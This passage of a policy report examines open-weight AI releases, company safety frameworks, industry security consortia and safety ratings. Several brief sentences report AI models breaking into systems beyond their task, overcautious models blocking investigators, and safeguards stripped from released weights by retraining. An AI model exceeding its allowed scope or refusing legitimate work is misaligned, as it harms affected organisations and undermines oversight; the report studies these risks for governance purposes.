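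No published experiment appears to have measured how much harm such delays prevent. The case for them rests on the plausible assumption that defenders will use the extra time.

### Licence terms

A licence can forbid harmful uses that the developer can't prevent. Amazon released Ergo, an open-weight model for programming and agents, under its own licence on 1 December 2026. According to KIberblick's *Amazon Ergo* (2026), the licence bans attacks on other people's systems and deliberate attempts to get around the model's safeguards.

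By the next day, altered versions with their safeguards bypassed were circulating on Hugging Face. Anyone who uses them breaks the licence, but Amazon would have to identify those users before it could enforce the licence against them. It can ask Hugging Face to take the files down, but it can't ask the same of everyone who has already copied them.

Licences work better on companies that can be identified and have something to lose. Amazon requires a separate contract from any business that offers Ergo to outsiders through an online service and has annual revenue above $20 million, including affiliates' revenue. The requirement is probably commercial, meant to stop rival cloud companies from selling Amazon's model. Amazon could also use these contracts for safety by requiring large hosts to filter requests and suspend abusive customers.

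Honest users would then mostly reach Ergo through services with some protection. A determined attacker could still run it privately, but would need expensive hardware. The smallest official version takes up 626 gigabytes and needs at least four or eight data-centre chips, depending on the type of chip. People can rent such machines, so the hardware requirement keeps out casual users more than organised criminals.

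### What company frameworks require before open release

Amazon is a useful test of company safety frameworks because it has published both a framework and a large open-weight model. In the framework, Amazon promises not to release a model that reaches a capability threshold without appropriate safeguards. The framework has no separate rule for open weights, although releasing weights changes how effective nearly every listed safeguard is.

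| Amazon's safeguard | After the weights are public |
|---|---|
| Removing dangerous training data | Works until someone retrains the model on that material |
| Training the model to behave safely | Further training can undo it |
| Filtering requests and answers | Works only where the host runs the filter |
| Making the model resist malicious fine-tuning | May slow an attacker, but has a poor record in tests |
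| Responding to incidents | Amazon can publish a correction, but users decide whether to install it |

Amazon also lists measures to stop outsiders from getting the weights, which have no purpose after an open release.

Read strictly, the framework would stop Amazon from publishing the weights of any model that reaches a threshold. The safeguards must "appropriately mitigate" the risk, for example by preventing malicious people from reliably using the dangerous ability, and no current protection for open weights has been shown to do that. Amazon may publish models that fall below the thresholds, so it matters a great deal whether the tests include a version retrained for misuse. Amazon promises to look for the outer limit of a model's abilities, but it lists benchmarks, attacks by experts, and studies of how much a model helps people as its methods, and doesn't mention retraining.

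Amazon has applied the framework to earlier models. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli et al., 2026) describes one such evaluation and mentions an earlier one of Amazon's Premier model. The framework commits Amazon to publishing information about safety tests with each frontier model, for instance in its documentation. Readers would expect to find this information for Ergo in its model card on Hugging Face. An evaluation like Nova's would be a reasonable minimum for Ergo, but a worst-case test would be more informative because outsiders can retrain the model.

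The framework for Grok also fits open weights badly because it limits how many restricted questions about weapons a model may answer. That limit makes sense for a closed model, whose refusals the company controls. If SpaceXAI carries out its plan to publish newer Grok weights, a model could meet the limit on the day of release and exceed it after someone outside the company retrains it. OpenAI avoided this problem with gpt-oss by testing what the model could do once it had stopped refusing.

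### Who is responsible for a jointly built model

Neither Mistral nor NVIDIA has publicly said whose safety framework applies to the base model they are building for the Nemotron Coalition. NVIDIA has a framework, and Mistral has to write one under the EU's code of practice. The two companies could set different thresholds or disagree about whether the model has reached them.

No model card or release test exists yet to settle the matter, because the first Nemotron 4 model is not due until early 2027. But the partners have to make some decisions before then. If they want to keep dangerous biology out of the model, they have to filter the data before they train the base model. If they want to limit its hacking skills, as Moonshot did, someone has to decide which practice tasks to leave out. That could be awkward in a coalition that includes cybersecurity companies, which may want the model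 to be good at finding flaws.

Some safety work could easily end up being no partner's responsibility. Mistral might regard the base model as unfinished and leave the safety tests to NVIDIA, while NVIDIA might assume that Mistral had filtered the data. The smaller members, whose work could give the model dangerous skills, may never see all of it. NVIDIA's framework also considers a model's intended use, which is a poor guide to the risks of a base model that anyone can adapt.

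Under the EU's AI Act, the main duties fall on the provider, roughly the company that puts a model on the market under its own name. For Nemotron 4, that would normally be NVIDIA. If Mistral published its own version, it would probably have duties too. These rules determine who has to answer to the authorities, but the partners still need to agree on who can stop the training or the release.

The coalition's members could solve most of the problem by naming one responsible company before training starts, publishing the framework it will use, and running a worst-case test on the finished model. NVIDIA is the obvious choice for the responsible company because it leads the coalition and announces its releases.

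The coalition's current model, Nemotron 3 Ultra, probably poses little risk. It scored 4.1 percent on a set of programming tasks that Amazon (2026) kept out of Ergo's training data, while Ergo scored 65.4 percent. These figures come from a competitor, and programming ability is only one sign of danger, but the gap is large. NVIDIA intends Nemotron 4 to catch up, and responsibility will matter more if it does.

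### The case for releasing weights anyway

Supporters of open weights can accept these weaknesses and still argue that closed models are not much safer. One of their arguments is that closed weights leak. Meta gave its first Llama model only to approved researchers in 2023, but the weights were on public file-sharing networks within about a week. Someone who steals a closed model can use it as freely as someone who downloads an open one, while honest researchers and defenders don't get that freedom.

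Closed models can also be misused without being stolen, since even GPT-6 Astra's refusals sometimes fail and attackers can divide a harmful project into questions that look innocent. For this reason, Wallace and colleagues used a version of o3 without refusals as a rough upper limit on what an attacker could get from the closed model. The models that broke into Hugging Face were closed.

Open weights also help defenders, as they helped Hugging Face investigate that break-in. Moonshot argues that they let more organisations check their own software for flaws. Hossain and colleagues needed access to the weights of 21 models to compare their resistance to tampering, so some of the best evidence about the dangers of open models exists because developers released them. O'Brien and colleagues, who work on those dangers, also credit open models with increasing transparency and spreading power more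 widely.

These are good arguments against treating closed models as safe, but weaker arguments that release makes no difference, because the developer of a closed model can still intervene when its refusals fail. Stealing weights from a well-guarded company also takes skill and risks arrest, unlike downloading released weights. The possibility of theft is more a reason to improve security at closed-model companies than to publish weights.

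The argument about defenders is the strongest, at least for software. Its strength depends partly on how far open models lag behind closed ones.

### The gap between open and closed models

The gap between open-weight and closed models was small in late 2026. Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), calculated from benchmark scores that Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best public closed models on 3 December. The best American open model, Ergo, was about six months behind. In October, the research group Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026).

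Averages like these hide large differences between tasks. Amazon's own comparison shows open models ahead on one programming test and far behind on long projects.

| Test | Best open-weight score | Best closed score |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (programming) | 77.9 (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | 75.2 (Fable 5.2) |
| AI SWE (Amazon's own programming tasks) | 65.4 (Ergo) | 85.3 (Opus 5.5) |
| Terminal-Bench Science 0.1 (scientific work) | 35.7 (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | 70.2 (Fable 5.2) |
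| Ultra Long Horizon (Amazon's own very long tasks) | 20.5 (Ergo) | 72.6 (Fable 5.2) |

Serious cyberattacks often require many steps in the right order, so open models' weakness on long tasks may help explain why they are further behind in hacking than in general ability.

Both sides of the debate over open models can cite the gap. If an open model is only three months behind, keeping one particular model closed won't keep its abilities from attackers for long, and defenders who can't get access to the best closed models lose little by using open ones. But people may also soon be able to use an open model, with no filters or monitoring, to do whatever a closed model can do today. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. If the cybersecurity gap stays at six to seven months, an open model could match Astra's hacking ability in March or early April 2027.

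That would give defenders about six months to use Astra and similar models to find and fix flaws. That may be enough time for a web browser, which most computers update automatically. It is much less useful for a factory or hospital that runs old software for years. Amodei's warning about biology applies even more strongly, because a vaccine can take longer than six months to develop.

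## How the commitments have been assessed

Researchers have graded AI companies on their safety practices several times. The consortia have had much less scrutiny, and most of it came within days of a launch, before there was much to examine.

### The Cloud Security Alliance's note

The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that publishes security guidance for cloud services and AI, is separate from the Open Secure AI Alliance despite the similar name. On 28 July 2026, the day after the Open Secure AI Alliance launched, the non-profit published a note calling the new group a standards body without a charter. It also objected that the group had no neutral host and no shared public repository for storing and discussing joint work.

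Two of these objections soon became outdated. On 4 August the Alliance opened a public repository for proposals, where The Linux Foundation invited comments on the SAFE draft. Members still keep most of their tools in their own repositories. The Linux Foundation became the group's host in September, which settled the question of neutrality, at least formally. The objection about the charter has lasted longer, since the home page still listed none then.

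The note's claim about the charter was correct, but its evidence was weak. It cited the Tom's Hardware article *OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic absent from Nvidia-led Open Secure AI Alliance*, which covers the companies absent from the group and the group's argument for open models but doesn't mention a charter.

Few organisations have a full set of rules the day after they launch. CoSAI took about three months to set up its technical steering committee, even though it started inside an established standards body. The lack of a published charter would therefore be a more serious criticism now than it was in July.

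"Standards body" was also a loose description, since the group mainly promised tools, though Tom's Hardware did list identity and audit standards among the group's aims. The Cloud Security Alliance had an interest in the comparison because it recommended its own frameworks, which compete with any guidance the new group might write. Its objections may still be right, but its note is not a disinterested outsider's audit.

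### Criticism from security practitioners

Infosecurity Magazine collected three practitioners' reactions in the launch week. Kevin Kirkwood of Exabeam wanted the major frontier developers to take part and asked for "agreed rules for liability when an agent exceeds scope". In its launch post, NVIDIA said that defenders need both open and closed models, which partly answers his point about the absent developers. But the Alliance has not proposed any liability rules.

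Suppose a shop's AI purchasing agent, which runs a Mistral model in NVIDIA's harness, breaks into a supplier's system. The supplier could blame the shop, the contractor that set up the agent, or either developer. SAFE would help the supplier learn what had happened, but would not determine who should pay. A consortium can't settle that question for outsiders, but it could write standard contract terms for its members, which would be useful because they include both sellers and buyers of agents.

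Gene Moody, field chief technology officer at the software company Action1, doubted that the Alliance could have much effect on models that people run on their own hardware. Once a model is cut off from its developer, he said, "safety controls become just another layer of software", which anyone with enough skill can remove. The tests of tamper resistance described earlier support his claim.

Tom's Hardware quotes the Alliance's reply that the risks of misuse "do not disappear in closed systems". This is true, but it doesn't answer Moody's point about what happens to safeguards in an open model. A better answer is that most of the Alliance's tools protect the company that installs them, and that company has no reason to remove them. Moody's criticism is a strong objection to any claim that the tools make open models safe in everyone's hands, but a much weaker one to the claim that they help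 defenders.

John Strand, who owns the firm Black Hills Information Security, said many new AI security initiatives were trying to set industry standards before governments could legislate, and that it remained to be seen whether they would be enough. The Alliance's lobbying against broad restrictions on open models fits his description, though it also asks for "clear rules against malicious misuse".

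Its speed so far gives some support to both sides. Members produced the SAFE draft eight days after the launch, faster than almost any legislature could have acted, but it was still a draft four months later.

### What the Open Secure AI Alliance has delivered

The table compares the Alliance's main pledges, including some by individual members, with the public record as of December 2026. "No public evidence" means that no result is public, though members may be working on the pledge privately.

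| Pledge | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Share open tools for securing agents | Shipped | NVIDIA lists dozens, most of them older than the Alliance |
| Publish research on agent harnesses | Shipped | StorageReview reports that NOOA is available on GitHub |
| Share open models for defence | Shipped | NVIDIA lists Mistral's Shieldstral and two of Cisco's Antares models |
| Show how agents can connect securely to business applications (Okta) | In development in August | NVIDIA |
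| Release weights of Grok models (SpaceXAI) | No public evidence of a release since the pledge | StorageReview reports only an intention |
| Exchange reports of AI incidents | Draft | The Open Secure AI Alliance lists SAFE as a request for comments |
| Fix and disclose vulnerabilities | Tools shipped, but no public count of fixes | Tom's Hardware quotes the pledge |
| Work with bodies such as OpenSSF on shared standards | No public evidence of a finished standard | The Open Secure AI Alliance invites members to take part |
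| Help shape guidance for policymakers | No public evidence beyond its policy statements | The Open Secure AI Alliance lists this as a reason to join |

A single company could have published each item marked as shipped. The pledges that need members to agree are still drafts or have no visible result. This is to be expected after four months, because negotiating a standard takes longer than publishing existing code, but it means there is little evidence yet of what the Alliance adds to its members' separate efforts.

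In its launch announcement, the Alliance also called for shared investment in datasets, evaluation frameworks and attack simulators, according to StorageReview. It did not say who would pay, so the call is hard to count as a pledge. No joint fund for this investment appears to have been announced.

NVIDIA also lists finished and unfinished work together. By August, the AI company Cognition had finished a test that measures alignment and security risks in models derived from open ones, while LangChain was still adding features that let agents resume interrupted tasks.

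OpenSSF, whose work the Alliance builds on, has made more visible progress over the same months. According to the Linux Foundation's *OpenSSF Welcomes New Members and Expands AI Security Resources*, by November OpenSSF had published a guide to finding and fixing vulnerabilities with AI and joined MOSAIC, a group that coordinates AI security guidance among organisations. The Alliance can't take credit for this work, although many companies contribute to both groups. Still, OpenSSF's progress suggests that the Linux Foundation can help competitors produce usable guidance together when a project has staff and established working groups.

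### The AI Alliance and CoSAI

When the AI Alliance launched three years ago, ITPro's *Meta and IBM launch new AI alliance, but where's Google and Microsoft?* reported that the Alliance planned to develop evaluation standards, produce a list of vetted safety tools and encourage people to adopt both. Its trust and safety evaluation project provides much of the list. It is less clear that the Alliance has succeeded in developing standards, because recommended tests become a standard when other organisations rely on them, and there is little public evidence that many do.

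CoSAI promised documents and has published them steadily. Its second-year review lists six publications, on subjects related to the first tasks reported in Axios' *Tech industry teams up to set AI security standards* (2024). These publications don't show how many companies follow the advice.

CoSAI therefore has the best record of the three groups in delivering on its commitments, partly because it set itself the easiest kind of task, writing papers, which a committee can finish without persuading anyone to change a product.

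### Scores for the White House commitments

Researchers have more material when they assess individual companies. In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including testing models before release, protecting unreleased weights and helping people identify AI-generated content. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored each company's public disclosures against a detailed rubric based on these commitments.

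OpenAI scored highest, with 83 percent, and Apple lowest, with 13 percent. The average was 53 percent. The companies scored particularly poorly on security of model weights, averaging 17 percent, and eleven of them received no points.

A low score can mean that a company did little or that it disclosed little. Apple is known for secrecy, so its score of 13 percent is weak evidence about what its engineers do. According to the study, companies' actions remain highly uncertain from public information, partly because the commitments were often vague and included no mechanism for monitoring compliance. The Open Secure AI Alliance has the same problem, since its published terms don't call for members to report what they have done.

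Seven of the sixteen companies now belong to the Alliance: Adobe, Amazon, IBM, Microsoft, NVIDIA, Palantir and Salesforce. Amazon and Microsoft were among the six highest scorers, all with at least 60 percent, and the other five members ranked lower. The companies were scored before the Alliance existed, so the scores reflect the kind of companies it attracted, not its effect on them.

The six highest-scoring companies were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum. They are also some of the richest AI developers, with large safety and policy teams that can produce the disclosures that earn points on the rubric. The study therefore can't establish whether membership makes companies keep their promises, because it can't separate the effect of the Forum from the effect of having those resources.

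### The AI Safety Index

The best-known current rating is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June. It used public documents, test results and a survey of the companies. The evidence covered 37 indicators in six areas:

- **Risk assessment:** tests for dangerous abilities, including tests by outsiders
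- **Current harms:** results on safety benchmarks, privacy, serious incidents and military use
- **Safety frameworks:** how companies identify, analyse, reduce and govern risks
- **Existential safety:** plans and research for keeping very advanced AI under control
- **Governance and accountability:** company structure and protection for whistleblowers
- **Information sharing:** transparency, reporting of incidents and positions on regulation

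Seven experts then graded each area from A to F against an absolute standard. They could decide how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades and kept the individual ones confidential.

No company received an overall grade above C+. The table shows the six that have joined or helped to found at least one of the consortia discussed here.

| Company | Score (out of 4.3) | Overall grade | Safety frameworks | Consortium |
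|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | CoSAI |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | CoSAI |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | CoSAI (through Google) |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | C- | AI Alliance, CoSAI |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | Open Secure AI Alliance (as SpaceXAI) |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | Open Secure AI Alliance, Nemotron Coalition |

The other three were the Chinese developers Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, which scored between 0.47 and 0.88. The institute did not grade NVIDIA, Microsoft or Amazon, so xAI and Mistral are the only graded companies that belong to the Open Secure AI Alliance under their own names.

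In explaining their grades, the reviewers said they found no procedure at xAI that connected a breached threshold to a decision about release, which made its thresholds "effectively non-binding". xAI's framework has numerical limits, as the institute recommends to other companies, but these are evidently not enough to make the thresholds binding. Mistral had published no full safety framework, and the reviewers thought its leaders consistently played down the risks of frontier AI.

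The index also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause development unilaterally if their models became too dangerous. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presented this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a durable replacement. The index's finding is more reliable than any of the grades, because anyone can compare the old and new versions of a published framework. Anthropic and the reviewers disagree about whether the change was a mistake.

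### How far to trust the grades

Small differences in index scores mean little. OpenAI fell from a C+ in the previous edition to a C, but its score of 2.28 was 0.02 short of another C+. If all seven experts graded every area and the areas counted equally, OpenAI would have kept its C+ if one expert had graded it about one step higher in three areas. xAI missed a D- by 0.05. The gap of about two points between Anthropic and xAI is much harder to attribute to small differences in grading.

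The five companies that answered the survey ranked in the top five. Careful companies may be more willing to answer, but answering also gave the experts more evidence, and taking part is one of the indicators. Z.ai scored only 0.01 points more than Alibaba Cloud, which did not answer.

The institute also gives companies credit for supporting its own causes. One indicator is whether a company endorsed the October 2025 statement on superintelligence, which the institute organised. This and the survey indicator are two of the ten indicators in one of six areas. With equal weights, the two would account for about 3 percent of the total, too little to change the general ranking.

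Some of the grades reflect matters other than company safety frameworks. For example, the experts criticised Anthropic for its military work, and the index covers user privacy. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) rightly cautions that the scores don't certify how safely particular models perform in use.

The three highest-scoring companies in the index keep their leading models closed, while the other six have all published the weights of important models. This may make the index look biased against open models, and one of its 37 indicators, on protecting safeguards from fine-tuning, is certainly harder for an open-weight developer to satisfy. But Mistral, for example, could have published a safety framework and a whistleblowing policy without closing any of its models.

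A bigger limitation is that the evidence predates the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's decision to rate GPT-6 Astra as Critical, and Anthropic's delay in training its next model. Either company could reasonably move up or down in the next edition.

### Other ratings of company frameworks

SaferAI, a French non-profit, rates how well companies manage risk. The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety report cards are out. How did the major companies do?* (2025) presented SaferAI's July 2025 ratings alongside its own index. Anthropic received SaferAI's highest rating, at 35 percent. SaferAI uses the same four headings as the index's section on safety frameworks: identifying, analysing, treating and governing risk. This makes agreement between the two less reassuring than it would be if their methods had been developed separately. The 2025 scores also predate the major revisions that companies made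 to their frameworks in 2026.

METR's comparison of the twelve published frameworks shows which elements they share, such as capability thresholds and conditions for stopping development, without grading the frameworks. It is more useful for learning what companies have promised than for judging whether they keep those promises.

The ratings differ partly because they measure different things. OpenAI got 83 percent for keeping its White House commitments and a C for its safety practices a year later. Both results can be fair. The White House study compared companies with their own promises, which were often vague, so a company could score well by promising little. The index compared companies with what experts think safety requires.

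### Why one scale cannot cover both

Ranking a consortium and a company on the same list would produce meaningless results. The Open Secure AI Alliance does not train a frontier model, so it has no dangerous-capability tests to grade and no release decisions to review. An F for risk assessment would reflect only the kind of organisation it is. A scale that counted shared security tools would put NVIDIA near the top without measuring how it decides whether to publish a model.

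Averaging the members' grades would not work either. The index grades only two Alliance members, out of the 122 names on NVIDIA's October list, and both received an F. Averaging the scores of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta would give CoSAI a C. That comparison would not show which consortium does better work. The institute stopped collecting evidence almost eight weeks before the Alliance launched, so membership cannot have caused either F.

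Assessors can rate a company by comparing its record of decisions with its own rules. A consortium has few binding rules, so assessors have to look for changes it has brought about in other organisations, and most of the evidence for those changes is not yet public.

### Measuring adoption

An assessment can measure whether people use the tools, but download counts are a poor guide because automated systems often download the same software again each time they build a program. If 200 companies each have a server that downloads a tool 5,000 times a year, the tool gets a million downloads a year from only 200 users.

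A better measure would be the share of members that run a tool on real work with its protections switched on. This matters for OpenShell, for example, which by default logs some violations of its network rules without blocking them. The Alliance could ask its members once a year and publish the totals without naming anyone.

An assessor would also need to know how many companies used each tool before July 2026. Safetensors and Cedar already had users, so the Alliance should get credit only for any increase in use, or for new combinations of tools its members created together.

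### Counting fixed vulnerabilities

One way to assess the Alliance's promise to fix software vulnerabilities is to count them, but the result depends heavily on what is counted. *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (Poireault, 2026) describes how AI tools have flooded the volunteers and small teams who maintain open-source software with security reports. The OpenSSL project, whose code encrypts much of the internet's traffic, went from about nine security reports and enquiries a month to roughly 70. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, called the Linux kernel's private security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable" because different researchers were using the same tools and reporting the same flaws.

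Many reports are now accurate, according to Christopher Robinson, OpenSSF's chief technology officer. There are too few people to deal with them. Quincy Castro, security chief at the software company Chainguard, said banks had used frontier models to find vulnerabilities that they were "not equipped to fix".

A consortium that measured its success by the number of reports it sent could therefore make the problem worse. Suppose its members send maintainers 1,000 reports, of which 600 are duplicates and 100 are wrong. The other 300 describe real flaws, and maintainers release fixes for 120 of them. The consortium should report those 120 fixes, with the time each took and an estimate of how many users installed it. Its members would do more good by writing the remaining 180 fixes than by finding another 1,000 flaws.

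Several groups may claim the same fix. Poireault lists five industry initiatives announced between May and July 2026 to deal with the flood, including Akrites, Chainguard's Athena and the Alliance. IBM and Red Hat started another, Lightwell, in May, and StorageReview also lists it among the Alliance members' contributions. If Lightwell repairs a package, IBM, Red Hat and the Alliance could each include the repair in their totals. A shared public list with one entry per fix, naming whoever did the work, would prevent double counting.

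### Checking incident reports

If SAFE begins to operate, the number of reports it receives will be hard to interpret, because a rise could mean more accidents or more honest reporting. An assessor could learn more by taking incidents that became public through victims, journalists or court cases and checking how many of them members had reported on time. If outsiders knew of 20 reportable incidents and SAFE had received reports on 12 of them, its coverage of known incidents would be 60 percent.

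Coverage of unknown incidents would probably be lower, since a company has less reason to report something that nobody else has noticed. The check would still catch members that stayed silent. An independent reviewer with access to the confidential reports could publish the percentage without revealing their contents. SAFE should also count how many companies adopt the tests and rules it develops from the reports, because the reports are only useful if someone changes a system as a result.

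### Testing members' own models

Independent tests can help to show whether members of a consortium that promotes safety are making their own models safer. *Toward a safer future* (Artificial Analysis, 1 December 2026) introduced an index of how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. The index combines four public tests with a new one that tries common techniques for getting around refusals. A model can't score well by refusing everything, which is sensible after the Hugging Face incident, in which overcautious models blocked investigators.

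Refusals are only part of safety, and the index does not measure whether an agent given an innocent task will break into another company's systems to complete it. A good score for an open-weight model also applies only until someone retrains it, so an assessor would need to add a worst-case test like the one OpenAI ran on gpt-oss.

An assessor would then have to compare members with similar companies that had not joined. Suppose members' models refused 70 percent of disguised harmful requests before the companies joined and 85 percent a year later. If nonmembers' models improved from 70 to 82 percent over the same year, membership could account for at most three points of the 15-point gain, and perhaps none, because companies that choose to join may differ in other ways.

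The comparison should cover decisions as well as test scores. An assessor could record whether each member publishes a safety framework, tests a retrained version before releasing its weights, and delays a release when the results are bad. The Alliance could ask its members about the first two in a short questionnaire. Delays are harder to verify from outside because a company that quietly postpones a dangerous model leaves little public evidence.
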